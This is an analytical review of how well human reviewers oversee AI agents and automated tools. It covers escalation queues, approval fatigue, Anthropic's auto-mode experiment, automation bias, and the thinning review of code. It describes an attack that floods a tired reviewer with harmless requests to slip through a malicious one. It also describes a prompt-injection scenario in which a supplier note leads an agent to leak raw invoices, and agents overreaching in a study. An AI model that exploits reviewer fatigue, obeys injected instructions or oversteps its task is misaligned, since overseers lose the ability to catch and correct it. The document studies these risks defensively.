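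Suppose a bank can recall a transfer for 30 minutes and its software flags suspicious transfers for the reviewer in the earlier example. With 10 alerts an hour, the average wait is 25 minutes and the bank meets Besanson's condition. With 11, the average wait is 55 minutes and the bank fails it. The average is a weak test, though, because even at 10 alerts an hour about three in ten transfers would wait longer than 30 minutes, too long to recall. To catch nearly all of them in time, the bank would need to look at the slowest cases and keep utilisation much lower, around 50%.

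Besanson's version of the formula allows several reviewers to share a queue. At 11 alerts an hour, adding a second reviewer would cut the average wait from 55 minutes to about 80 seconds. Besanson also argues that under heavy load it can be better to halve the number of escalations, for example by having the agent plan around known limits, than to hire more reviewers. In this small example, halving the alerts would cut the wait to about four minutes, which is longer than with a second reviewer but avoids the extra salary.

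A company can also block a type of action, or change the rule that triggers escalation. A rule that escalates cases earlier leaves more time for review, but it usually escalates more cases too. Besanson warns that the extra load lengthens the wait steeply as utilisation approaches 100%.

If no reviewer is free in time, Besanson requires the system to refuse the action. Allowing it by default would remove human control at the busiest moments. In one of the paper's examples, a purchasing agent must hold any order of €50,000 or more for up to 600 seconds while it waits for a manager. If the manager handled requests at the rates used above, about one order in five would expire unread at 10 requests an hour, and about one in ten at 6 requests an hour.

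Those refusals stop good orders as well as bad ones. Holding an order also changes what the time limit means, because an order that hasn't gone out doesn't need to be undone. The 600 seconds are then a deadline the company chose, and the company could extend it if late parts cost less than refused orders. Besanson's condition is most useful for actions that take effect before anyone reviews them, and for cases where waiting causes the harm, such as responding to a break-in.

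### Why escalating everything may be less safe

If reviewers tire, sending them more cases can weaken their checks on the cases that matter. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this for an AI coding agent, which edits files and runs commands. In the simulation, a program gives each proposed action a risk score, lets low-scoring actions run, and escalates the rest to a person. Turan used 125 deliberately difficult actions and labelled 83 of them as needing approval or a block.

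The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until she reaches her capacity. After that, her chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, the system was safest when it escalated 64% of actions, and 42% of the dangerous ones still got through. Escalating everything let 57% through. With a capacity of 50, the system was safest when it escalated 72% of actions, which let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% under full escalation.

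Turan took the idea of a tiring reviewer from earlier research and assumed the shape of the fatigue curve, without fitting it to data from people. As Turan says, the simulation finds it best to escalate only some decisions because of that assumption, so the result is not a finding about human reviewers. Experiments can measure how far attention declines. The simulation also omits the mistakes real reviewers make when fresh and their recovery after a break.

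In this model, escalating fewer actions is safer only if the program's risk scores are better than chance. On Turan's curve with a capacity of 25, reviewing 80 actions is worth about 52 perfect reviews, and reviewing all 125 is worth about 61, so the last 45 reviews are poor but still catch something. If the scores were no better than chance, escalating everything would therefore be the safest policy, even with this tired reviewer. Escalating less helps because the actions the program lets through are mostly safe, and skipping them lets the reviewer reach the dangerous ones earlier, while she is still alert. The model therefore doesn't support reviewing fewer cases at a company that cannot rank them by risk.

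An attacker could also exploit reviewer fatigue. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones, sent to a reviewer with a capacity of 25. When the system escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless ones were enough to get the malicious action approved 40% of the time. When it escalated only 26%, the attack failed until the stream reached about 100 actions, but by about 250 it succeeded roughly 80% of the time under either policy. An attacker who can generate requests freely can always send more, which is an argument for capping how many any one reviewer receives.

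## Controlled experiments on people who check machine output

In Turan's simulation, the reviewer catches every dangerous action until she tires. In an experiment with more than a thousand people, most reviewers missed the dangerous action even early in the session. Reviewers did much better in smaller experiments with other tasks, and the differences between the experiments suggest some of what reviewers need.

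### One dangerous command among routine ones

In manual mode, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks the user to approve commands before it runs them. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on several subscription plans. Auto mode replaces most approval requests with a classifier, a program that decides which commands are too dangerous to run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change partly with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers recruited through a research vendor.

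The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the dangerous command, while the classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining counts can be found by subtraction.

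| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier also blocked, but only six (5%) of the 116 it missed. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. Some of the commands probably resembled harmless ones closely enough that both the testers and the classifier missed them.

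In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison notes that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He accepts that it is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims, especially those about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

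Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop looks like approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate, but fatigue can explain only a small part of the misses, since testers let through about 83% of the commands even early on. The drop may also have occurred because testers who clicked quickly got through more prompts, so that the late group contained more people who were careless from the start. Anthropic does not report whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random, or how many testers reached 50 prompts.

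The experiment's strengths are that it used the same commands for the testers and the classifier, and that it included enough people that chance would shift the testers' rate by only about two percentage points either way. However, Anthropic ran the comparison to support a product decision it wanted to make, and it does not say who selected the dangerous commands or whether its engineers had trained the classifier on similar ones.

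The setting may also have made testers less careful than they would be at work, since they could not lose their own files and approving a destructive command in a disposable environment is not entirely unreasonable. Knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. Each tester saw one dangerous prompt, which is realistic because such commands are rare. But a single observation per person cannot show whether a few testers read everything or most of them read occasionally. If a few people do read everything, a company could assign important approvals to them.

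The most serious omission is the false-alarm rate, the share of safe commands that the classifier blocks. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100% in this experiment. If an agent issued 10,000 commands, five of them dangerous, the classifier would stop four or five of the dangerous ones. It would also block about 100 safe ones if its false-alarm rate were 1%, or about 1,000 if it were 10%. Anthropic says that users in ordinary work reject 3% of permission prompts, but gives no comparable figure for the testers or the classifier in the experiment. The result is therefore strong evidence that these testers were poor at spotting a rare dangerous command, but weaker evidence about how much better the classifier would be as a replacement.

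### Experiments in which people refused more unsafe actions

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) reported both kinds of error in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and had each judge 12 requests from an AI agent, six safe and six unsafe. In one scenario, a user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so a reviewer has to know where the file's contents came from to judge the request.

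Twenty volunteers used each of four approval screens. The table gives the share of requests they refused.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a log in time order | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
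| The same facts arranged around the action's consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Hossain and colleagues estimate that arranging the same facts around the consequence cut unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a cut of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. They did not publish their analysis plan before collecting the data, and they call the results exploratory.

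Reviewers using the last screen were quicker than those with the log and refused at least as many unsafe requests, so time alone does not explain the pattern. More time probably helps mainly when reviewers have something relevant to read. A reviewer who spends a minute on the words "send report.csv to the auditor" still cannot learn from them that the file contains raw invoices.

Even with the short description, these volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the rate among Anthropic's testers, but their task was different. Half of the volunteers' requests were unsafe, they had done two practice trials, and they had nothing to do but judge requests. Anthropic's testers had code to write, and the dangerous prompt interrupted that work.

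The volunteers' refusals of safe requests would matter much more in ordinary work. If one request in 1,000 were unsafe, people who refused at the rates in the table's last row would turn down about 142 safe requests for each unsafe one they received. After a few days of this, they would probably become less suspicious and catch fewer unsafe requests.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested people without software backgrounds on more familiar tasks. American participants received $10 to supervise an agent through a simulated day of e-mail, travel and personal errands. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Yan preregistered the study and analysed data from 113 participants.

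The 34 participants who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreach and let 94.1% of the necessary actions run. They were therefore discriminating between actions, although they spent only about eight seconds on each decision. All the screens described actions in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, so participants needed no technical knowledge to recognise a lounge pass that nobody had asked for.

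Whether some of the overreach was objectionable was also a matter of preference. Thirty of the 34 participants approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which was outside the task. Excluding that call, participants blocked 68% of the overreach. Approving a helpful call is much less clearly a mistake than approving a command that destroys a database.

Yan's design also gives some evidence about the base rate, the share of cases that are wrong. In another group, an AI model let eight of the necessary actions run and sent the remaining ten to the participant. Overreach made up 70% of the requests these 44 people saw, compared with 39% in the group that reviewed every action. They had about 12 seconds of attention for each request, yet they blocked 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than the other group. A higher share of bad cases therefore did not make people better at refusing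 them here. Perhaps the participants assumed that the model had already dealt with anything serious.

A third group of 35 set their own rules in advance and blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action. Most of their rules required the agent to get approval first, and they usually gave it. Yan assigned some of this group without randomisation after extending recruitment, so this comparison is less reliable.

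### When the machine is usually right

Research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, began well before AI agents, and much of the early work was about pilots. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka distinguishes omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, from commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation without checking it or despite contrary evidence. In the supplier payment example, a manager makes an omission error if she overlooks a changed bank account that the software has not flagged, and a commission error if she pays a fraudulent invoice because the software recommends it.

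Skitka gave 80 students a simplified flying task with 100 events that needed a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced events and suggested responses. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Skitka had told the students that the aid could make mistakes and that their instruments were always right.

On the six unannounced events, students without the aid responded 97% of the time and students with it 65% of the time. (The average of 2.44 missed events that Skitka also reports implies 59%.) Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the screen. They still gave more correct responses overall, 88.7 out of 100 compared with 83.7, because the aid was usually right. An aid like this makes sense when all errors do about the same harm, but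 it is dangerous when the few cases it misses are the ones where errors do the most harm.

Warnings helped only a little. In another experiment with 144 students, Skitka displayed the word "Verify" beside each instruction for half of them, which made no difference. Telling students that they must check every instruction did not help significantly either. Teaching them about omission and commission errors reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed as many unannounced events as before. That difference seems reasonable, because people can question an instruction they see on the screen but have no cue to look for an event that the machine does not report.

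Professionals can be just as vulnerable. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 50 mammograms to 27 radiologists. The radiologists believed they were seeing suggestions from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. To build trust, the researchers made the suggestions for the first ten images correct, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

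In the main part of that experiment, three in ten suggestions were wrong, far more than in most working systems, and the radiologists still followed many of the wrong ones. Frequent errors evidently do not stop reviewers from accepting wrong suggestions once they have come to trust the machine. Hossain's volunteers, by contrast, had no record of good recommendations to rely on. Their screens described the agent's proposed action but not whether it was acceptable.

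More recent clinical studies have found similar effects. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice raised the chance of an accurate decision about tenfold, while wrong advice made people less accurate than they were unaided. According to the review, explanations from the AI do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Companies that hope to make approval meaningful by attaching reasons to each recommendation may therefore be disappointed, since a fluent explanation could make a wrong answer more persuasive.

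Training and motivation seem to reduce automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a randomised study in breast imaging, found much less of it among doctors with more training (odds ratio 0.09). But the sample included only 20 residents, and they read written cases instead of images.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives a wider comparison, counting nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that resembled their own work. Three of the nine did too, and those three found much weaker evidence of bias. Five of the nine relied on online workers who had no stake in the task and wanted to finish quickly. The survey suggests that lack of incentive is a large part of the cause. However, expertise and incentive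 go together in these studies, so they cannot show which matters more. Either would be a reason to expect better checking from a finance manager reviewing her own budget than from Anthropic's testers, though the radiologists' results are a reason not to expect too much.

### Accountability and the quality of the AI

If lack of incentive is the problem, making reviewers answer for their decisions should help. Researchers have tested this since the 1990s, with mixed results. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) proposed accountability as a remedy in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* and tested it on two groups of people. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied the question again in 2000, and Wilkins, in a later review, cites them as finding that accountability improved performance.

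In a simulated combat task, 52 students identified targets with help from an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports that students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those whom the researchers held accountable.

Accountability had less effect on professional pilots. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had them fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they were accountable had no significant effect. In a later analysis of the same data, whether pilots said they felt accountable for their performance did matter. People who feel responsible may already be more careful, so this result does not show that a company could produce the feeling. Pilots probably also start an experiment feeling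 more responsible than students do, so an instruction would add less.

These experiments all involve people who expect to explain their own choices, which is more specific than having their name on an approval form. Accountability seems likely to work only if someone examines what the reviewer did, just as effort in the experiments on pairs of monitors recovered once people expected feedback on their individual performance.

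Another possible remedy is to give reviewers a less accurate AI. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argued that reviewers have less reason to pay attention as the AI improves, so a better AI can lead to worse joint decisions. To test this, he hired 181 professional recruiters to each judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants, which he could check against their scores on an international skills test. The recruiters earned their normal hourly rates plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. He randomly assigned them perfect recommendations, an AI that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI.

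Recruiters with the 75% accurate AI spent longer on each application and followed its recommendations less often than recruiters with the 85% accurate AI. Dell'Acqua found that the recruiters with the less accurate AI also made better judgements, but the difference was statistically significant only on a measure that combined each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence, and not on whether the decision was right.

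Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, used the published regression results to calculate how often recruiters were right. They were right about 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the worse AI and 74.4% with the better one. The better AI alone would have been right 85% of the time. Recruiters using it must have overruled it in at least one case in ten to do so much worse, and they were usually wrong when they did, so their main problem was not blind acceptance.

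Collins concludes that the company should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one. He also doubts that the effect of AI quality would replicate, partly because the recruiters' instructions differed in wording as well as in the percentage. The instructions described the better AI as having performed "very well" and the worse one "well", and this wording might have changed how people behaved. He is more optimistic that the finding on time and effort would replicate.

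His conclusion seems right when all mistakes are equally harmful and the machine is clearly more accurate. But approval chains often exist because some mistakes are far more harmful than others. A reviewer who lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if she stopped one ruinous payment a year. Dell'Acqua's experiment gives no evidence that reviewers can do this, and Anthropic's gives some evidence that they often cannot.

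### A second checker, and judging before seeing the answer

Hospitals have long asked two nurses to check certain medicines, so they are a useful place to test the four-eyes principle. Douglass and colleagues ran a randomised trial with simulated patients. PSNet's *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018) reports that pairs of nurses identified more errors than nurses checking alone. In a commentary on the trial, Berdot wrote that double-checking seems effective but needs more evaluation.

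Results from real wards are less encouraging. Westbrook and colleagues, whose abstract IVTeam reproduces, watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in a paediatric hospital. Most double checks were primed, meaning that the second nurse had information from the first that could influence her. Primed double-checking did not reduce the number or severity of errors compared with a check by one nurse. The study was observational, so nurses may have double-checked riskier medicines more often, which could have hidden some benefit. Still, a large study of ordinary practice is a better guide to routine checks than a simulation in which nurses know that researchers are watching.

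Skitka's experiment with 144 students also compared people working alone with two-person crews. Adding a second person made no difference to either kind of error. Both crew members saw the same recommendations from the same aid, like two reviewers who consult the same altered supplier file. The co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems, which may be similar to a manager answering e-mail between approvals.

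One remedy is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see anyone else's. Cymek's inspectors did not reduce their effort when the first inspector's marks were hidden, but those marks came from a person, and there is less evidence on hiding a machine's answer. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025) tested whether physicians change an initial decision after receiving AI advice. Recording the initial decision lets researchers distinguish a physician's own mistake from one the AI caused, which is impossible with most approval logs.

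Judging first would still leave the reviewer to decide what to do when she and the machine disagree. The same trial's introduction cites an earlier trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed cases with or without help from a language model. The help did not significantly improve their diagnoses, although the model alone did better than they did. The recruiters also gained little from a more accurate adviser. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of human judges and likewise found it hard to help people who know that an AI is usually, but not always, right.

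A manager who forms her own view of an invoice before seeing the software's recommendation has to read the whole file, so the software saves her no time. The company would have to choose which cases deserve an unaided judgement.

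## Company records of review after automation

None of these experiments followed reviewers for months while their workload grew. Company records can cover such a period, but they seldom show whether the reviewers were right.

### A company told to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company e-mailed its engineers a target of doubling productivity within twelve months by using AI. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed code change that a developer submits for review, and merging adds it to the main code. The company placed no limit on what engineers could spend on AI tools.

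*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of new pull requests as AI-authored.

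The doubling alone does not show how much AI contributed, because the target and several new AI models arrived in the same period. Comparing developers who used AI with those who didn't would also mislead, since early adopters were already far more productive than their co-workers. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after first using an AI coding tool, and subtracted the change over the same months among co-workers whose AI use had not changed. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design, "staggered" because developers started at different times.

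Suppose a developer starts using AI in September and goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26, while colleagues whose AI use stays the same go from 20 to 22. The method attributes four of her six extra pull requests to AI. If everyone had reacted to the target by splitting work into smaller pieces, both figures would have risen and the effect of the splitting would have cancelled out.

The method fails if the September adopters were already speeding up, or if they changed something else about their work in the same month. Their output was flat before adoption, which suggests they weren't already speeding up. A simultaneous change is harder to rule out. However, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, whereas splitting work into smaller pull requests would have reduced it, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain in output.

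Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing as she used it more. In the estimate preferred by He and colleagues, AI had raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. But the size of the effect is uncertain. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet started using AI, give average gains of about 14% and 18%, and neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. The increase in volume itself is certain, and it mattered more to reviewers than its cause.

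### Where the extra pull requests went

The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI program reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share that received a review with a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that received a silent approval, in which the reviewer writes nothing, stayed at about half. These figures compare one company before and after, without the comparison group that supports the estimates of output.

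Applying the shares to the growth in volume gives a rough idea of the numbers involved.

| What human reviewers did | Early 2025, per 100 pull requests | April 2026, per 310 pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote at least one comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved silently | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests than before. There were more reviewers, and the median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout. But approvals without comments roughly tripled, and pull requests that no person reviewed increased ninefold. It looks as if each reviewer could do a fairly fixed amount of close reading, and most of the additional pull requests were not read closely.

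Bartolucci and Vivo's model predicts something similar, because a busier reviewer sensibly stops checking the drafts she considers least risky. The records do not show whether this company's reviewers chose the least risky changes to approve silently.

The fall in written comments suggests that review became less thorough, but it does not measure this directly. A reviewer can read 40 lines carefully, find nothing wrong and approve them without comment, and good code should produce many such approvals. AI review programs also wrote about half of all comments at the company, so they may have made the obvious remarks before a person looked.

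Waiting times suggest that reviewers were overloaded. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a commented human review took at least about 63 hours from first commit (the first saved version of the change) to merging. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The threshold for all merged pull requests peaked at about 66 hours, then fell because more of them bypassed human reviewers. Late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, which shortened the queue by giving reviewers fewer cases rather than by speeding up reviews.

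Reviewers do not seem to have scrutinised AI-written code less than other code. He and colleagues compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was announced, people were about as likely to review the AI-labelled pull requests and wrote about 9% more comments on them, and these pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging. The company decides which pull requests get the label, and the labelled ones may have been more complex in ways the analysis missed.

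### Why stable revert rates are only partly reassuring

Developers can undo a faulty change with another pull request, called a revert. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, and the share did not rise for individual developers when they started using AI. It should have risen if thinner review had let many more serious faults through.

He and colleagues also looked for bug fixes that followed soon after a merge. Authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository (the store that holds a project's code) within seven days of merging an AI-labelled pull request than after merging one without the label. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. Authors were therefore busier after merging AI-labelled code, but bug fixes increased only slightly more than new features.

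This is good evidence against a sudden loss of quality. If a change crashes the product, users complain within hours and someone reverts it. Slower harm would cause few reverts in the same period. Engineers won't revert a change for a security hole they haven't found, and once other code depends on a badly designed feature, removing it may be harder than keeping it. The AI-authored share rose most steeply after November 2025 and the records end in April 2026, so much of this code had been in use for less than six months. Reviewers also find some faults by reading code, and they were reading a smaller share of it.

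However, at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown to 2.6 times their earlier number, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they cannot tell whether engineers were clearing a backlog of old bugs or fixing new ones in AI-written code.

Even if quality did hold up, the records don't show why. The AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, or the silent approvals may never have caught much. Which explanation is right matters to a company deciding whether to keep human approval, and the company could test this by planting errors and seeing who finds them.

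### Open-source projects and the accounts that submit most

A much wider set of records suggests that review coverage depends heavily on where changes arrive. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) studied 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. It compared early 2024 with October 2025 to June 2026, and counted a review only if a person other than the change's author gave it within eight weeks.

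A pull request counted as AI-assisted if it carried a recognisable trace, such as an automatic note from a coding tool. About 17% did by the second quarter of 2026. Many tools leave no trace, so the other group certainly contains some AI-written code, which probably makes differences between the groups look smaller than they are.

People reviewed about 80% of merged pull requests without detected AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. In June 2026, the rates were 78.8% and 71.2%. But when Bodkin and colleagues averaged the repositories' review rates, weighting each by its number of regular contributors, the June rates were 78.2% and 78.1%.

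A gap can disappear in this way even if no reviewer treats AI changes differently. Suppose a project with 50 contributors reviews 80% of its AI changes and 80% of its other changes, and a project with five contributors reviews 70% of each. The large project merges 100 AI changes and 900 others, and the small one merges 900 AI changes and 100 others. Counting every change equally gives a review rate of 71% for AI changes and 79% for the rest. Weighting each project's rate by its number of contributors gives 79% for both.

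The real gap may have arisen in the same way, because AI changes went disproportionately to busy projects with less review. That would fit the finding from the software company, where people reviewed an author's AI-labelled changes at about the same rate as that author's other changes. The unweighted figures are still the right ones for judging the total amount of unreviewed code, since an unreviewed change can do harm in any project.

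Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, or more than three a day, and called them fleet operators. They defined the group by volume alone and did not infer how much AI the accounts used, although the name suggests people running many AI agents.

People reviewed about half of these accounts' merged pull requests in early 2024 and 20% by June 2026. In repositories active in every quarter, people reviewed 44% in June 2026, so part of the fall came from repositories that entered the data later. Meanwhile, the accounts' share of all merged pull requests rose from 4.7% to 15.2%.

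These few accounts explain nearly all of the decline in overall coverage. Based on summed monthly counts, people reviewed 77% of merged pull requests from all other accounts in both early 2024 and June 2026. With the high-volume accounts included, coverage fell from 76% to 68%. Maintainers worried about unreviewed changes might therefore do better to limit how much one account can merge without review than to impose a new rule on every contributor.

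Written comments declined more widely. On reviewed pull requests without detected AI use, people wrote 3.96 comments per thousand lines in early 2024 and 1.82 in June 2026. On AI-assisted pull requests, they wrote 1.44 in June 2026. Bodkin and colleagues think this suggests that reviewers were paying less attention.

Much of the drop comes from longer pull requests, though. By their counts, the average reviewed pull request without detected AI use grew from about 370 lines to 600, and comments on each one fell by about a quarter, from 1.45 to 1.10. AI-assisted pull requests also received about 1.1 comments each. The line counts include automatically generated files, which few reviewers would read closely. If most of the extra lines were in such files, attention fell by closer to a quarter than a half.

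### Approving commands and rejecting plans

A pull request usually reaches a reviewer after the AI agent has finished writing the code, while permission prompts arrive as the agent works. According to Anthropic, users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

Many users have also chosen to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without a prompt. Anthropic says 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost the same in practice. If these are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent close to blanket permission. A quarter of interactive sessions also started with permission checks switched off.

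In an approval chain, granting an agent standing permission amounts to raising its authority limit, or sometimes removing it. A log of answered prompts omits every command that standing permission let through, so someone who studied only the log would overestimate how much of the agent's work people were reviewing.

The 97% approval rate could result from either careful or careless review of the prompts users do see. If 3% of an agent's commands are unwanted, a user who reads every command and refuses exactly those will approve 97%. A user who refuses 3% at random will also approve 97%, but she will let through nearly all the unwanted ones. If only one command in 1,000 were unwanted, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Prim's CFO probably approves most of the invoices she receives too, because most are genuine.

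A company can only tell careful users from careless ones if it knows which commands they should have refused. The experiment with 1,053 testers included a planted dangerous command that they should have refused, so it is much better evidence of careless approval than the 97% figure.

The rejected plans suggest that people will push back when they have something worth deciding. A plan describes many steps, and the user sees it before the agent starts work, when a sentence or two is enough to change direction. But a user may reject a sound plan because she wanted something else, so the 39% figure does not measure how often people catch errors. People who ask for plans may also care more about the task than those who let the agent begin at once.

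Anthropic used an AI model to grade any harm the agent had done in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, where a classifier replaces most approval prompts.

The comparison favours the classifier, but users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The data include only flagged sessions, so they cannot show how often either mode leads to harm overall. Anthropic published the data to justify making auto mode the default.

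Removing prompts may also move the burden to a later reviewer. Anthropic says that people on its Team and Enterprise plans who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. Some of its customers let agents run overnight and have engineers review the finished pull requests in the morning. If those engineers are as busy as the reviewers at the software company, removing prompts could improve safety at that step but reduce it at pull request review.

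### Radiologists who overrule an AI tool

Some hospitals have records of what professionals did when they disagreed with software. *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, reports that in a study of over 32,000 scans, radiologists overrode the software on roughly one scan in 50, and nearly nine out of ten of those decisions were correct. It argues from this that companies should invest in experienced people, but it does not name the study.

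The figures match those from a study at the hospital system Northwell Health, which the medical news site DOTmed reported in May 2026. Over 18 months, a tool from the company Aidoc analysed scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. It flagged suspicious scans to help radiologists decide which were urgent. Specialist chest radiologists settled disagreements between the radiologist and the tool, siding with the radiologist in 88.7% of them and with the tool in 11.3%, as Respiratory Therapy also reported.

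The radiologists did less well in an earlier version of the results. In December 2024, AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* reported on a conference talk, which found the radiologists right in 545 disagreements (77%) and the tool right in 163 (23%). The tool's share halved before publication, so the "nine in ten" figure may depend a good deal on how the experts settled doubtful scans.

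The word "overrode" also covers two different acts. AuntMinnie's percentages imply that radiologists reported a clot on about 453 scans that the tool had not flagged, and were right about 85% of the time. They dismissed about 255 of the tool's warnings and were right about 63% of the time, which means more than a third of the dismissed warnings were correct.

The experts examined only the disagreements. If the tool missed a clot and the radiologist trusted it, the scan counted as an agreement and nobody looked again. Skitka called this an omission error. About nine in ten scans showed no clot, so a high rate of agreement was likely in any case. The study therefore supports the claim that radiologists were usually right when they overrode the tool, but it cannot show how often they failed to override it when they should have.

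Radiologists at Northwell could also see the tool's warnings before they reported. They presumably accepted many of its good catches, so those cases never appeared among the disagreements. An older study, *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, ran an AI tool on the scans of 3,316 patients after radiologists had reported on them, so the radiologists could not see its warnings. They had missed a clot in 60 of the 717 patients who had one, and the tool missed 23. Including false alarms, the tool was right in roughly three-quarters of the disagreements. Most of the clots that radiologists missed were in the smallest branches of the arteries.

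The rate of disagreement also depends on what researchers count. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, the software and the radiology report differed on 546 of 650 scans, because any difference in the number, size or location of nodules (small growths) counted as a disagreement. A radiologist who reviewed those cases sided with the original report in all but two. That is an impressive record for the radiologists, though a reviewer with the same training may make some of the same mistakes.

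Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed a similar tool for longer, using 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists read at a large academic health system. In the first year with the tool, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then levelled off. The radiologists may have learned that the warnings were usually right, or they may have stopped questioning them. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say the data fit either explanation.

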